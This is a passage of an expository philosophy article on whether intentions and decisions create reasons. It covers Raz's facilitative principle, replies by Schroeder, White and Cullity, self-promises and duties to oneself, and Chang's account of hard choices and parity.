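### The facilitative principle

Raz assumes that if something is valuable, everyone has a reason to engage with it unless that is deeply impossible. On this view, you have a reason to go to a fine concert tonight even if it has sold out, but no reason to attend the party in ancient Athens that Plato described in the *Symposium*.

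Often you have to do something else first. To get to Oxford, Raz has to get out of his chair and then, say, put petrol in the car or buy a train ticket. He calls all such preliminaries *facilitating* steps, and he calls a sequence of them a plan. His *facilitative principle* is, in substance:

> If you have an undefeated reason to do something, you have reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans open to you that would facilitate your doing it.

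A reason is undefeated when no competing reasons are better, though others may be just as good. Suppose you can see only one of three films today. A and B are equally good choices, and C is worth seeing but not as good. You have a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy a ticket for B, but no reason to buy both. You also have a reason to see C, but the better reasons to see A or B defeat it, so it gives you no reason to buy a ticket for C.

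Reasons for means also depend on circumstances in a way that reasons for ends do not. If your grandmother lives on Easter Island and an airline strike has grounded all flights, you still have a reason to visit her today, but no reason to buy a ticket for today.

The principle applies whatever you intend. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and has not made feeding her two-year-old child properly one of her ends. She plainly has a reason to feed the child, and it would make no sense to say that she has no reason to buy food. Raz thinks the same holds for optional activities, such as reading Conrad's *Lord Jim*. Until she settles on something else, she has a reason to get the book.

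The principle gives the poisoner no reason to buy the poison, because he has no reason to kill his uncle that could transfer to buying it. Raz can still explain why the poisoner might *think* he has a reason to buy it. People who have an end normally believe it is worth having, so the poisoner treats his supposed reasons for the murder as reasons for buying the poison. His mistake is to think he has reasons for the murder. Even someone who eats chocolate against her own judgement counts the taste in favour of eating it, and she can also count it in favour of opening the box.

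### A failure to function

Raz also has to explain what is wrong when a woman says that she has resolved to buy a certain car, that she knows she can't buy it without making an offer, and that she never intends to make one. Something is wrong whether or not the car is worth buying. Raz denies that her resolution is a reason to act, so he can't explain the problem by saying that she has ignored that reason.

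Raz answers that she isn't functioning properly. A rational person must be able to stop deliberating at a sensible point, stick to a conclusion without becoming stubborn, and act on it. People value these abilities for making them effective, and he thinks being an effective agent is not a separate good from being an agent, since anyone who tries to do something tries to succeed. He credits Bratman with the idea of judging the process instead of the result. If the poisoner forgets to buy the poison, the result is better than if he had remembered, but he has still fallen short of a standard of rational agency.

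Raz thinks this standard applies to more than means and ends. A lecturer who cares about teaching well, and believes this requires detailed comments on essays, may be too weak-willed to write them. Another may believe he ought to care about teaching well but be too weak-willed to start caring. Only the first neglects the means to an end he has, but Raz thinks both fall short of the same standard. The "myth" in his title is that there is a distinctive kind of rationality for choosing means.

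In his reply, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, Raz goes further and denies that Broome's wide requirement is correct. He describes a smoker who has twice failed to quit gradually. The smoker still intends to quit, and now believes that the only way is to stop all at once. He hasn't yet formed the intention to do that, because he is building up his resolve. So he intends an end without intending what he believes to be the necessary means, yet Raz doesn't consider him irrational so far. Broome could reply that the smoker must already intend to stop all at once when he feels ready. Raz says the smoker might have such an intention but doesn't need one, since a rational person can form the intention when the time seems right.

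Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, accepts the distinction between having reasons and functioning well, but thinks Raz was too quick to abolish instrumental rationality. If the two lecturers make the same mistake, we could widen the term to cover anyone who fails to act on his own view of what to pursue. Sobel compares this failure to an invalid argument, and a mistake about what is valuable to a false premise. Raz replied that widening the term was "just playing with words". Their dispute hardly matters for the bootstrapping problem, because neither proposal makes the poisoner's intention a reason to buy poison.

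Raz's disagreement with Wallace matters more. Like the cognitivists, Wallace had traced the woman's irrationality to inconsistent beliefs about whether she can buy the car and whether she intends to make an offer. Raz doubts this explanation. A false belief that you can do something is usually harmful because it leads you to waste effort, but she makes no effort. He also argues that a contradiction shows only that at least one of your beliefs is false, which is no reason to give up any particular one. Wallace answered, in a passage Raz quotes, that one of these beliefs is about her own intentions, so she can restore consistency by changing what she intends. Raz agrees that she can, but says that this doesn't give her a reason to change her intention.

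He had another motive for denying that there is any reason to avoid contradictions as such. If there were such a reason, the poisoner might have a reason to buy the poison, because buying it would be a way for him to avoid a contradiction.

### Schroeder's argument that the reason comes back

Raz had used reasoning of this kind against the view that people have a reason to satisfy Broome's wide requirement. Applied to the poisoner, the argument is:

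1. He has a reason to do at least one of two things: give up the murder or buy the poison.
2. Buying the poison would bring him into conformity with that reason.
3. People have reason to do what would bring them into conformity with the reasons they have.
4. So he has a reason to buy the poison.

Since the conclusion is unacceptable, Raz denies that there is a reason to satisfy the requirement.

In *Instrumental Mythology*, Schroeder (2005) finds it plausible that reasons transfer from ends to means. If you have *a reason* to buy a gallon of milk and the shop sells two brands, you seem to have a reason to buy brand A and a reason to buy brand B, but no further reason to buy both. By contrast, if you *ought* to buy the milk, it doesn't follow that you ought to buy brand A.

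Schroeder then turns the argument against Raz. On Raz's account, a man who intends a murder but neglects to buy the poison is not functioning properly. If there is any reason to function properly, the man has a reason to either give up the murder or buy the poison, since he could function properly by doing either. By the facilitative principle, he then has a reason to buy the poison. Raz can avoid this conclusion only by denying that there is any reason to function properly. Schroeder finds that hard to believe, because Raz himself calls proper functioning an ideal and it would be surprising if it had no good effects.

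Raz answers that an ability can be valuable without being valuable every time you use it. It is good to be able to swim, but you don't have a reason to swim whenever you could. The same is true of hearing, which you can't turn on and off at will. Raz thinks the ability to reason matters more, because someone who loses it completely, as in advanced dementia, is no longer a person. But he sees no value in being rational about how to carry out a murder.

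He also says that we may have reasons to listen but cannot have reasons to hear, and that reasoning is similarly automatic. This is less convincing, because most philosophers accept that there are reasons for beliefs, even though we don't usually choose what to believe either.

Lastly, he describes John, who needs milk for his baby and can get it only by going to the shop. John should go to get the milk. He will be irrational if he stays at home, but it would be odd to say that he should go *in order to* avoid irrationality. The example shows that John doesn't need to think about his own rationality, which is also true on Kolodny's transparency account, but it doesn't quite prove that he has no reason to be rational.

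The comparison with swimming and hearing is the strongest part of the reply. An ability can be valuable even when a particular use of it isn't. This was a problem for Bratman, who wanted to justify particular acts by the usefulness of the habits behind them. Raz can accept it, because he doesn't claim that functioning properly does any good in a particular case.

One can also reject Schroeder's argument by denying that reasons spread to every way of conforming to them. Broome denied this, using the example of avoiding hunger by suicide. Raz replied that you might have a reason for the suicide, though one too weak to be worth mentioning. He thinks that if your only reason to stay alive were to water a flower that would die in two days anyway, it would no longer be clear that you had no reason for suicide. Broome also notes that the facilitative principle, as Raz states it, covers only undefeated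 reasons. So the poisoner could have a reason to be coherent, but if stronger reasons defeated it, the principle wouldn't pass it on to the poison. But Raz rests his argument on the more general claim about conformity, which isn't limited to undefeated reasons.

Rippon offers cases that are harder to explain away by saying that the reasons are very weak. You might have a reason to get some money so that you can buy a lottery ticket, but that is no reason to sell a ticket you already have. Or suppose everyone has a reason to speak the language of whatever country they are in. As far as France is concerned, you would conform to this reason if you either spoke French or weren't in France. If the reason transferred to each of these means, you would have a reason to speak French in England.

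Rippon thinks we misread the word "or". When someone says that you can have milk or lemon in your tea, you take them to mean that you can have milk and that you can have lemon. Similarly, when we hear that the poisoner has a reason to give up the murder or buy the poison, we think he has a reason for each. But he may only have a reason to avoid keeping the murder plan while not buying the poison. If so, both Raz's argument against the wide requirement and Schroeder's argument against Raz fail.

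Schroeder suggests that we should perhaps accept the conclusion. Telling people that they have a reason to eat their car sounds like nonsense. It sounds a little less absurd once you explain that the car contains their recommended daily allowance of iron, and that this is an extremely weak reason. We normally mention reasons only when they are worth considering, so a claim that there is "a reason" to do something sounds false when the reason is tiny. Schroeder thinks this could mislead us about whether an aspiring axe-murderer has a reason to sharpen his axe. He admits that he doesn't know what to think when the ends are intentions, since he is more interested in whether *desires* give us reasons.

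This weakens the appeal to our reactions to evil plans, but it doesn't answer Bratman's point that even a tiny weight would tip the balance between options that were close enough. Rippon adds that if the murderer's reasons are so weak, it is hard to see why neglecting them makes him seem so obviously irrational. Raz says the evil cases were only meant to be vivid. He argues that if you are ill, your reason to take medicine is that the illness threatens your health, and that having made recovery your goal is not a further reason. A tree's leaning north is no reason to go north, and he asks why your intending to go north should be any different. He allows exceptions where some further consideration explains why an act of will matters, as with promises and certain decisions.

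### Two holidays and two tickets

In his reply, Raz mentions two holidays he might take next spring, one on a Greek island and one in the American Southwest. Suppose his reasons for each have a weight of 10. He can take only one, and he needs a ticket to Athens for the first and a ticket to Phoenix for the second. According to the facilitative principle, he has a reason to buy each ticket but no reason to buy both.

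That seems right while you are undecided. Now suppose you settle on the Southwest and are certain not to go to Greece. If your decision leaves your reasons unchanged, the reasons for the two holidays still weigh 10 each, and you still seem to have just as much reason to buy the Athens ticket. But buying it would waste money.

White raises the same problem with an example in which he could spend an afternoon with his friend Gilly, who lives to the north, or at a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Once he has chosen the exhibition, walking north would be pointless.

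Raz's partial answer is that your reason to take the steps within a plan is *conditional* on your having adopted the plan and pursuing it. He makes a similar point about goals in general. For someone trying to run a marathon every day in August, running one on the 20th is crucial, but for anyone else it is just a chance to find out what a marathon feels like. Having the goal brings into force, or strengthens, a reason that already existed for anyone who might adopt the goal. This happens only if the goal is worthwhile, so the goal of murdering someone has no such effect.

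On this view, you have a reason to buy the Phoenix ticket because the Southwest is worth visiting and you are going there. Your decision therefore affects your reasons, but only if the end already had something in its favour. Raz doesn't try to say exactly what condition the end must meet. For instance, it isn't clear whether you have a reason to buy the ticket if you chose a worthwhile holiday but had more reason to take the other one.

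### How much weight passes to a means

One could instead say that the Athens ticket is pointless because it is so unlikely to get you to Greece. Brunero and Kolodny have both proposed that your intentions matter as evidence of whether a step will be useful. White quotes Kolodny's principle that you have a reason to take a means if there is some chance that it will help bring about the end, and that the strength of this reason depends on that chance and on the strength of your reason for the end.

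In 2017, Matthew Bedke discussed how much weight passes to a means that only improves your chances of reaching the end. Suppose the reasons for going to the Southwest have a weight of 10. If you book today, you have a 90% chance of getting there. If you don't, you still have a 60% chance, because there may be seats left next week. Multiplying 10 by 90% gives booking a weight of 9, but 6 of that comes from the chance you would have anyway. Booking raises your chance by only 30 points, so it seems its weight should be 3.

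The difference matters if booking today has a drawback with a weight of 5. If the reason to book has a weight of 9, it outweighs the drawback, so you should book. But booking is worth 9 minus 5, or 4, while waiting is worth 60% of 10, or 6, so waiting is better. Giving the reason to book a weight of 3 leads to the right choice, because the drawback then outweighs it. So it seems better to count how much a means *raises* the chance of success, at least where weights and probabilities combine in this simple way.

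The calculation also shows how bootstrapping can return. Suppose your reasons for going to the Southwest have a weight of 12, your reasons for going to Greece have a weight of 10, and you need a ticket to get to either. While you are undecided, you would be 50% likely to use whichever ticket you bought. Then you carelessly decide on Greece, which raises the chance that you would use a ticket to Athens to 90% and lowers the chance that you would use one to Phoenix to 10%.

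| | Reasons for the holiday | Weight for the ticket before deciding | Weight for the ticket after deciding on Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece (Athens ticket) | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Southwest (Phoenix ticket) | 12 | 6 | 1.2 |

Before you decided, you had more reason to buy the Phoenix ticket. Now you have much more reason to buy the Athens one, though you have learned nothing new about either place. White objects that making a mistaken choice shouldn't give you more reason to carry it out in this way. He agrees that you can use an intention to predict what you will do, but he thinks you shouldn't rely on that prediction to decide whether you have good enough reasons to carry out the same intention.

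A travel agent might be right to sell you the Athens ticket if she knew that you would go to Greece whatever she said. But you can still change your mind, so you shouldn't treat your own decision as a fixed fact, the way you would treat the chance of an air strike.

### Taking the means for the sake of the end

White proposes that if you have a reason to pursue an end, and an act is necessary for it, you have a reason to do that act *in order to* achieve the end. The other views concern reasons to buy a ticket to Athens, whatever you might be buying it for.

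So you have a reason for the combined action of buying a ticket to Athens in order to holiday in Greece, and you still have it after you decide on the Southwest. But if you bought the ticket without intending to go to Greece, you wouldn't be doing what you had reason to do. White compares this to a 9am meeting, which gives you a reason to reach the office just before 9. If you do, you also arrive before noon, but if you arrived at 11, you wouldn't be doing what you had reason to do.

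The weights are correct, because your reason to buy each ticket for the sake of its holiday depends on your reason to take that holiday. Those reasons have weights of 10 and 12, and your careless decision changes neither. Since the poisoner has no reason to kill his uncle, he has no reason to buy poison in order to kill him.

White supports the proposal by considering excuses. Suppose you have a strong moral reason to join a protest, but at least as good a reason to visit your mother in hospital, and you can't do both. If you skip the protest and stay at home watching *Seinfeld*, you can't defend yourself by saying that the protest would have prevented you from visiting your mother. That fact was a reason to skip the protest in order to visit her, which you didn't do.

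Raz also has to explain why it seems a mistake to walk north once he has decided on the exhibition. Following Bratman, he says that because of his intention, the question he now has to answer is how to get to the exhibition. He has no reason to walk north as a way of getting there.

Few means are strictly necessary, so White extends the principle to any step in a course of action that would achieve the end, provided the step isn't superfluous. A reason to give a toast at your brother's wedding is a reason to write a speech, but it isn't a reason to give the speech and then dance, even though doing both would include giving a toast.

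Critics may object that a person's motives shouldn't affect what she has reason to do. White considers a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson in which a dying patient is in terrible pain and wants a drug that will relieve it but also kill him. His doctor would give it to him only out of revenge. It seems absurd to conclude that she has no reason to give him the drug. White replies that, whatever her motives, she has a reason to give it in order to relieve his pain. She wouldn't be doing that if she gave it out of revenge, but the patient would get the drug if she did what she has reason to do.

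Cases in which you haven't made up your mind are harder. Raz points out that it can be rational to take an option on a cottage on the Greek island, to keep the price down, before you intend to go. You aren't yet taking it in order to have the holiday, though White could say that you are taking it to keep the holiday available, and that this is also a worthwhile end. But if every half-considered possibility supplies an end of this kind, you could again have reasons to prepare for many holidays you will never take.

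## Reliance and promises to oneself, 2008 onward

Raz and White tried to explain our reasons for taking the means to our ends without claiming that intentions add to those reasons. But a decision can change a person's reasons in ways that the bootstrapping objection doesn't rule out, and Cullity described three of these ways in 2008.

He accepts the objection itself. Suppose the doctor's drug, instead of killing you, would merely do you no good and give you a mild rash. If deciding to take it gave you a reason strong enough to outweigh the rash, your false belief that you ought to take it would become true just because you had made a decision based on it.

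### What a decision can change

A decision can change how much effort it takes to do something else. If you are already in the supermarket queue when you notice that a better toothpaste was 5 cents cheaper, it may not be worth going back to swap.

The same thing happens with larger amounts. Suppose a week in Lisbon would be worth $900 to you but cost $500, and a week at home would be worth $600. You should stay at home, but you miscalculate and buy a $500 ticket that covers everything and that you can't return or sell. Now suppose your mistake is instead to pay a $200 deposit to a travel company that goes bankrupt and keeps your money, and any other company would still charge you the full $500.

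| | Value of the trip | Still to pay | Gain from going | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before you pay anything | $900 | $500 | $400 | $600 |
| After you buy the ticket | $900 | $0 | $900 | $600 |
| After you lose the deposit | $900 | $500 | $400 | $600 |

You should go once you have the ticket, but if you have lost the deposit, you should still stay at home. You may feel that you have to go to avoid wasting the $200, but that money is gone whatever you do.

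The change after you buy the ticket is compatible with the bootstrapping objection, because your new reason comes from the ticket, as in Broome's case of the trip to Paris. If a friend had given you the same ticket, you would have had just as good a reason to go without having decided anything. This kind of change also doesn't give the man who wants to poison his uncle a reason to do it. If he has already paid for the poison, the murder will cost him less from now on, but a lower cost isn't a reason to do something that has nothing in its favour.

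A decision can also matter when two options are equally good. Cullity imagines choosing a holiday in Tasmania over one in Melbourne, though neither is better. The next day someone offers him some spare maps. He now seems to have a reason to take the map of Tasmania but none to take the map of Melbourne. Raz faced a similar difficulty over the ticket to Athens.

Cullity's explanation is that at first he had sufficient reason to go to either place and a decisive reason not to go to both. If his decision will in fact take him to Tasmania, going to Melbourne would mean going to both. So he no longer has sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, or to take a map of it. On this view the decision removes a sufficient reason without adding one, whereas Ruth Chang thinks the will can create a reason in some cases of this kind.

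The explanation may prove too much. Suppose Melbourne would have been better and he chose Tasmania by mistake. He still has a decisive reason not to go to both, and he will go to Tasmania unless he changes his mind. The same reasoning seems to show that he now lacks sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, but he ought to change his mind and go there. Cullity himself says that you can't make reasons go away by ignoring them. It seems safer to conclude only that he has no sufficient reason to go to Melbourne *as well as* Tasmania, which was already true before he decided.

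The remaining change involves decisions that people make together. Suppose twelve households share a garden and vote seven to five to dig a pond, when a vegetable plot would have been better. Cullity argues that when people have to act together, disagree about what to do and have time to discuss it, fairness often requires them to decide by an inclusive and impartial procedure and then to do what they decided. So the households have a reason to dig the pond, even though they should have voted for the vegetable plot.

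Here a mistaken decision is a reason to act because the households owed each other fair treatment before anyone voted. Cullity concludes that a decision to do something can be a reason to do it only when there is some further reason to do it. A person who decides alone to take up the piano has no fellow voters to treat fairly, so the further reason would have to come from something else.

### Relying on your own intention

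One possibility is that people rely on their intentions. If you intend to spend the weekend in Chicago, you can plan to see a basketball game there on Saturday and meet a friend for lunch on Sunday. In *Planning on a Prior Intention*, Alonso (2020) asks what state of mind lets you make these further plans.

David Velleman thinks that intending to be in Chicago involves a commitment to the belief that you will be there, and that the intention couldn't support further plans otherwise. He asks why anyone should plan on your being there if you have no view about whether you will be. Bratman replies that your intention normally gives you grounds to believe you will be there. When it doesn't, you can make conditional plans, such as seeing the game if you get to Chicago and cooking dinner at home if you don't.

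Alonso thinks that people can plan on their intentions more directly than this, even when they have doubts. Suppose you hear that airline workers may go on strike. You no longer believe that you will get to Chicago, but you don't believe that you won't. You might still rely on being there and buy a ticket for the game.

To *rely* on something, in Alonso's sense, is to be disposed to deliberate, plan and act on the premise that it is true. A climber relies on a rope when she plans her descent on the premise that it will hold her. Belief also guides planning, but we judge a belief by whether it is true and reliance by whether it helps us achieve our ends. A mathematician can rely on a claim she thinks is false to derive a contradiction from it. People can also choose to rely on something for a practical reason, but Alonso thinks they can't choose their beliefs this way.

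He holds that relying on something is justified only if you have an end and good reasons to think that relying will help you achieve it. If relying will help only when what you rely on is true, as with the rope, you must also lack sufficient evidence that it is false. So while the strike is only a possibility, you may be justified in relying on being in Chicago, because you want to see the game and might well get there. If the airlines cancel every flight and you have no other way to travel, you are no longer justified, however firmly you intend to go.

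Alonso offers this as a theory of how people plan on their intentions, not of why they should carry them out. But relying on an intention can lead you to spend money. Once you have bought the basketball ticket, it gives you a reason to go to Chicago, just as the other ticket gave you a reason to go to Lisbon. If you have only thought about which restaurants to try, you lose nothing by dropping the plan.

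Your friend's reliance on you is different. Suppose he turned down another invitation because you encouraged him to expect you for lunch on Sunday. If you stay home without telling him, you let him down. Some philosophers explain promises in much the same way, which suggests comparing an intention to a promise to yourself.

### Two accounts of promising

If I promise to collect you from the airport, I seem to gain a reason to go there. Philosophers disagree about where that reason comes from.

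On an *expectation account*, such as Neil MacCormick's, a promise gives me a reason to act because of what I have led you to expect. Suppose I promise to pick you up. You count on me and don't book a taxi, so you will be stranded if I don't come. I encouraged you to count on me, so I have a reason not to let you down.

On a *power account*, such as Raz's, to promise is to exercise a *normative power*, an ability to change people's obligations by an act meant to change them. Someone who gives away her bicycle by saying "It's yours" uses such a power. When I promise you a lift, I give you a claim on me, and I owe you the lift even if you think I will forget and have arranged to take the bus.

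Matthew Noah Smith has since used promises, along with love, to question the bootstrapping objection. But defenders of expectation and power accounts both try to explain why a promise doesn't create a reason out of nothing. Defenders of an expectation account appeal to the harm or wrong of letting people down. Defenders of a power account have to explain why we have the power, perhaps by pointing to the value of being able to give each other such claims. Either way, the promise depends on some further reason, as Cullity requires.

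An expectation account doesn't obviously support promises to oneself. If you promise yourself to run every morning and buy expensive shoes because of that promise, you have some reason not to waste them. But if you haven't relied on the promise, nobody loses anything when you give up running, and your own change of mind can hardly surprise you. A power account looks better because it doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. However, on that account the person who receives a promise can normally cancel it, so you could release yourself from a promise you made to yourself.

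### The release argument

In "On Duties to Oneself" (1959), Marcus Singer argued that this makes it impossible to owe anything to oneself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If you owe someone something, that person has a right against you.
2. Anyone who has a right against you can give it up and release you.
3. Nobody can release himself from an obligation.
4. So nobody can owe anything to himself.

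Suppose you promised yourself you would go for a run, but it is raining and you don't want to go. If you owed the run to yourself, you could release yourself from the obligation and go back to bed. Singer thinks that an obligation you can escape this way is not an obligation. Thomas Hobbes had made a similar point about sovereigns. He thought that a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him was never subject to the law.

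According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, Singer held that people who say they have promised themselves something are really expressing their resolve to do it. If he is right, a promise to yourself to run is just an emphatic intention to run, so it can't explain how intentions give us reasons.

The most popular reply, especially among followers of Kant, is that we can't waive our duties to ourselves. That may be true of a duty to respect yourself, but it gives little support to self-promises, because promises are a standard example of something people can waive. Defenders of self-promises have more often held that people can release themselves from them.

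### Bound until released

Habib (2009), in *Promises to the Self*, gives an example of a person who literally owes herself something. An army paymaster has to pay every soldier in her battalion, including herself, and she owes herself her wages in the same sense that she owes the others theirs. He also observes that most churches impose some duties only on their clergy and allow clergy to resign. Priests have those duties even though they are free to leave.

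*The Importance of Self-Promises* (Rosati 2011) applies this point to promises. If you promise to help a friend move house, she can release you whenever she likes, but you have to help unless she does. Rosati argues that a promise to yourself likewise binds you until you actually release yourself, even though you could do so at any time.

Muñoz (2020), in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to show that this is consistent. Hobbes's reasoning seems to depend on the principle that if you may make something permissible, it is permissible already. With ◊ standing for "it is permissible that", we can write this as:

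◊◊p → ◊p

Suppose you want to ride your neighbour Carol's bicycle. You may ask her, and if she agrees, you may ride it. So you may make it permissible to ride the bicycle. But if you haven't asked, you may not ride it, so the principle is false.

The bicycle example shows that an obligation you can escape can still bind you until you escape it. It is less clear that releasing yourself from a promise works the same way. Asking Carol is a separate act from riding her bicycle, and you could do either without the other. But when you decide to stay in bed, it is hard to say what else you would have to do to release yourself from your promise to run.

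### A duty that gives no reason

Muñoz recognises this difference and concludes from it that, although you can have duties to yourself, the ones you can waive give you no reason to comply.

He reaches this conclusion by considering promises to very accommodating people. Suppose I have promised to collect you from the airport, and know you would gladly release me and find another way home. On Muñoz's view, I still have a duty to collect you, but it isn't itself a reason to drive to the airport, since I could just as well phone you and be released. I have a reason only to avoid leaving you waiting without first being released.

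He supports this with a principle he calls *Stability*, which says that the force of a reason not to do something can't depend on your not doing it. A reason has to be able to persuade you, and it couldn't if it disappeared whenever you chose to act against it. Your promise to run fails this test if choosing to stay in bed cancels it.

If Muñoz is right, self-promises are possible, but they don't help show that intentions are reasons. You could obligate yourself to run and still have no more reason to run than before.

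Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, argues that a person can't have a duty without having a reason to fulfil it. In one of Schaab's examples, a painter called Francis destroys his masterpiece because his brother ridicules it, and later blames himself. If Francis owed it to himself not to destroy the painting, his self-blame seems appropriate. But if the duty gave him no reason to keep the painting, he may have had sufficient reason to destroy it, and then it is hard to see what he could blame himself for.

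Schaab also thinks that Muñoz misapplies Stability. My duty to collect you from the airport ends if I phone and you release me, but not if I simply fail to turn up. So its force depends on whether you have released me rather than on whether I go. A self-promise could satisfy Stability in the same way if releasing yourself took more than deciding to break it.

### Making release harder

Several philosophers have therefore looked for limits on when people can release themselves. Kanygina (2022), in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence*, argues that a release has no effect unless it is autonomous. As Schaab reports, she contrasts a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado with a leading scientist who does so after deciding that the possible discovery is worth the risk to her health. Kanygina thinks the scientist has released herself from a duty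 not to harm herself, but the student has not. On this view, you can't cancel your promise to run just because you feel lazy.

In a 2021 paper, Schaab suggested that we owe some duties to ourselves *as* occupants of particular roles. Suppose you owe it to yourself as a philosopher to finish a paper, but tonight you would rather play video games. You can release yourself from that duty only for reasons that matter to you as a philosopher, and wanting to play games isn't one of them.

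Paul Schofield doubts that a duty really binds someone who can release herself from it, and compares her to a prisoner who has the keys to her own handcuffs. He thinks we can owe duties to our future selves. In two months you may wish that you had worked on the paper tonight. You can't now speak for that future self, so you can't now release yourself from the duty. Muñoz objects that this would make it wrong to have your wisdom teeth out, because you can't consent on behalf of the person who will be groggy and uncomfortable in the dentist's chair. Schofield could reply that we owe less to our future selves than to other people, but Schaab points out that Schofield would then have to explain why.

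Schaab also tries to show that Schofield should accept duties to one's present self. If your future self could travel back in time and release you from working on the paper, you would still have to work until she did. The same would be true if she contacted you by telepathy. So, Schaab argues, you should still be bound if you already occupy the point of view from which you can release yourself, provided the release has to come from that point of view. This last step is the most doubtful, because your future self might refuse to release you, but you can decide for yourself what to think "as a philosopher", and your wish to play games could easily influence the answer.

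Rosati sees the other half of the dilemma for her view in the fact that, even if self-promises are possible, it is unclear why we need them, though it is clear why we need promises from other people. In 2015 Jorah Dannenberg answered that a self-promise is an activity of the will that preserves and protects what a person values. He thinks that people can make such promises without distrusting themselves, and that a sincere promise to someone else also involves a promise to oneself. This gives self-promises a purpose, but it suggests that their importance depends on the values they protect, and a promise to yourself to poison your uncle would protect nothing of value.

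### Whether an intention is like a self-promise

Even if promises to oneself bind us and give us reasons, ordinary intentions may not, because they are much easier to get out of. If you decide to see a film tonight and later decide to read instead, your intention to see the film is over. You don't need to release yourself from anything, and you haven't wronged anyone. If you had promised a friend you would see the film with her, you would still owe her your company after changing your mind, unless she let you off.

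This makes it difficult to treat every intention as a small promise to oneself. If you can cancel a self-promise just by changing your mind, it is like an intention, but by Muñoz's argument it gives you no reason to act. If cancelling it takes autonomous reflection, as Kanygina thinks, or reasons that belong to a particular role, as Schaab thinks, it may give you a reason, but it is not much like an intention, which you can drop on a whim.

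Some decisions may be closer to promises than others. Habib treats a pledge to stay sober as a promise to oneself, which seems natural, because a drinker who takes the pledge expects to want a drink and means to refuse it anyway. If she had a drink and said she had simply changed her mind, we might think she had let herself down, though we wouldn't normally think this of someone who changed her mind about which film to see.

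Cullity's concertgoer is more like the person choosing a film, because she made no pledge to herself. A theory of self-promises can't explain why it is irrational of her not to buy a ticket unless it shows that she promised herself something merely by deciding to go.

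## Ties and reasons created by the will, 2009 onward

Someone who decides which film to see tonight often has no more reason to choose that film than another, and her decision isn't a promise to herself. Some philosophers who otherwise accept the bootstrapping objection make an exception for such cases. They hold that when a person's reasons leave a choice open, she can settle it in a way that gives her a new reason.

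The oldest example is Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. A hungry ass stands midway between two equal bales of hay. It has no more reason to eat one bale than the other, so if it needed a stronger reason to choose one before it could move, it would starve.

In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. You *choose* an option when you take it because you prefer it to the others. You *pick* an option when you are indifferent between those available and just take one, as you might take one of several identical cans of soup. Picking isn't irrational, since you have a good reason to take a can and any of them will do.

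Suppose the ass picks the left bale. Once it has taken a few steps, that bale is nearer, which is a reason to carry on towards it. Before it moves, though, nothing about the hay has changed. It would still be foolish for the ass to keep changing its mind, because it would starve. But this is a reason to stop reopening the question, and settling on the right bale would have worked equally well. So exact ties give little support to the idea that an intention is a reason to do what you intend.

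### When a small improvement makes no difference

Many choices feel open even though the options are very different. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) describes a test that distinguishes these choices from exact ties. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and judge that neither tastes better to you. You then improve the pie by adding whipped cream. If the pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the improved pie would now be better than the sorbet. But you may still judge that neither is better. If so, they weren't equally good to begin with.

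This is hard to explain by ignorance, because you are the authority on how things taste to you at the moment. If a single number measured the pleasure, and the pie and the sorbet both scored 10, adding cream worth 1 point would put the pie ahead by 11 to 10. The test suggests that no such numbers describe your comparison.

The test doesn't show how the two desserts are related. One answer is that they are *incomparable*, meaning there is no overall truth about how they compare. Chang thinks they are *on a par*, a fourth way for things to compare besides being better, worse or equally good. She points out that a generous slice of pie gives more pleasure than a thimbleful of sorbet, so we can compare the two kinds of pleasure. In ordinary portions the desserts are close in value, but too different in quality to be exactly equal. Others, including Broome, think it may be indeterminate which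 option is better. Chang objects that it would then be reasonable to settle a hard choice arbitrarily, which seems wrong when you are choosing a career.

| Relation between the options | Does a small improvement always settle the matter? | Response that Chang thinks fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Yes | Pick either |
| Incomparable | No | "Plump" for either, without guidance from reasons |
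| On a par | No | Commit to one, or drift into it |

### Turning back at the mountain

When a small improvement to one option doesn't settle which to choose, a person can do badly through a series of choices that each seem permissible. In an example Broome gave in 2001, God has told Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Broome supposes that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, though they aren't equally good. So Abraham may set out for the mountain. When he gets there he may also turn back, since saving Isaac is still no worse than obeying God. But by then the journey has damaged the trust between father and son, so turning back leaves them worse off than if they had stayed at home.

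The same thing can happen with money. Suppose you have a place on a piano course (A) and can exchange it for free for a place on a course about Hume (B). Changing back costs $50. The courses are on a par, and $50 is too little to make either better than the other.

1. You exchange A for B, which is permissible because B is no worse than A.
2. You pay to change back, which is permissible because A minus $50 is no worse than B.
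3. You now have the place you started with and $50 less.

If you did this ten times, you would lose $500. If the two courses were exactly equal, you couldn't get into this position by permissible steps, because A minus $50 would be worse than B, so you ought to stay where you were.

This is one of the better arguments for thinking that decisions create reasons. If choosing the Hume course gave you some extra reason to stay on it, changing back would be a mistake. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), Chang says that even a person who had merely picked an option in such a case would arguably have most reason to keep it, since otherwise other people could go on extracting money from her. But Chang doesn't think this shows that the will creates reasons. Having a child or telling a lie can also change your later reasons, and it doesn't follow that your will is their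 source.

Broome's own solution applies his requirement to carry out an intention unless you repudiate it, and adds no reasons. Abraham can't go home while still intending the sacrifice, but he can deliberately change his mind at the mountain without violating any requirement.

One might add that Abraham should have thought ahead. If he knew that he would turn back, his real alternatives were to stay at home or to make a harmful journey for nothing, and he should have stayed. But this criticism applies only to changes of mind that people foresee, not to an Abraham who sincerely expected to go through with it. Perhaps that Abraham is not at fault, since people who choose reasonably at every step can still end up badly. It is harder to accept that someone who has paid the same fee ten times chose reasonably each time.

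### Willing something to be a reason

Chang's argument that the will can create reasons has a different starting point. Suppose you could become a philosopher or a trapeze artist. You have investigated both careers, taken advice and thought about every consideration on each side, but your reasons still don't determine which to choose. In her phrase, they have "run out". You are *practically certain* of this, meaning you are so confident that checking again would be irrational, as you may be about having turned off the kitchen lights.

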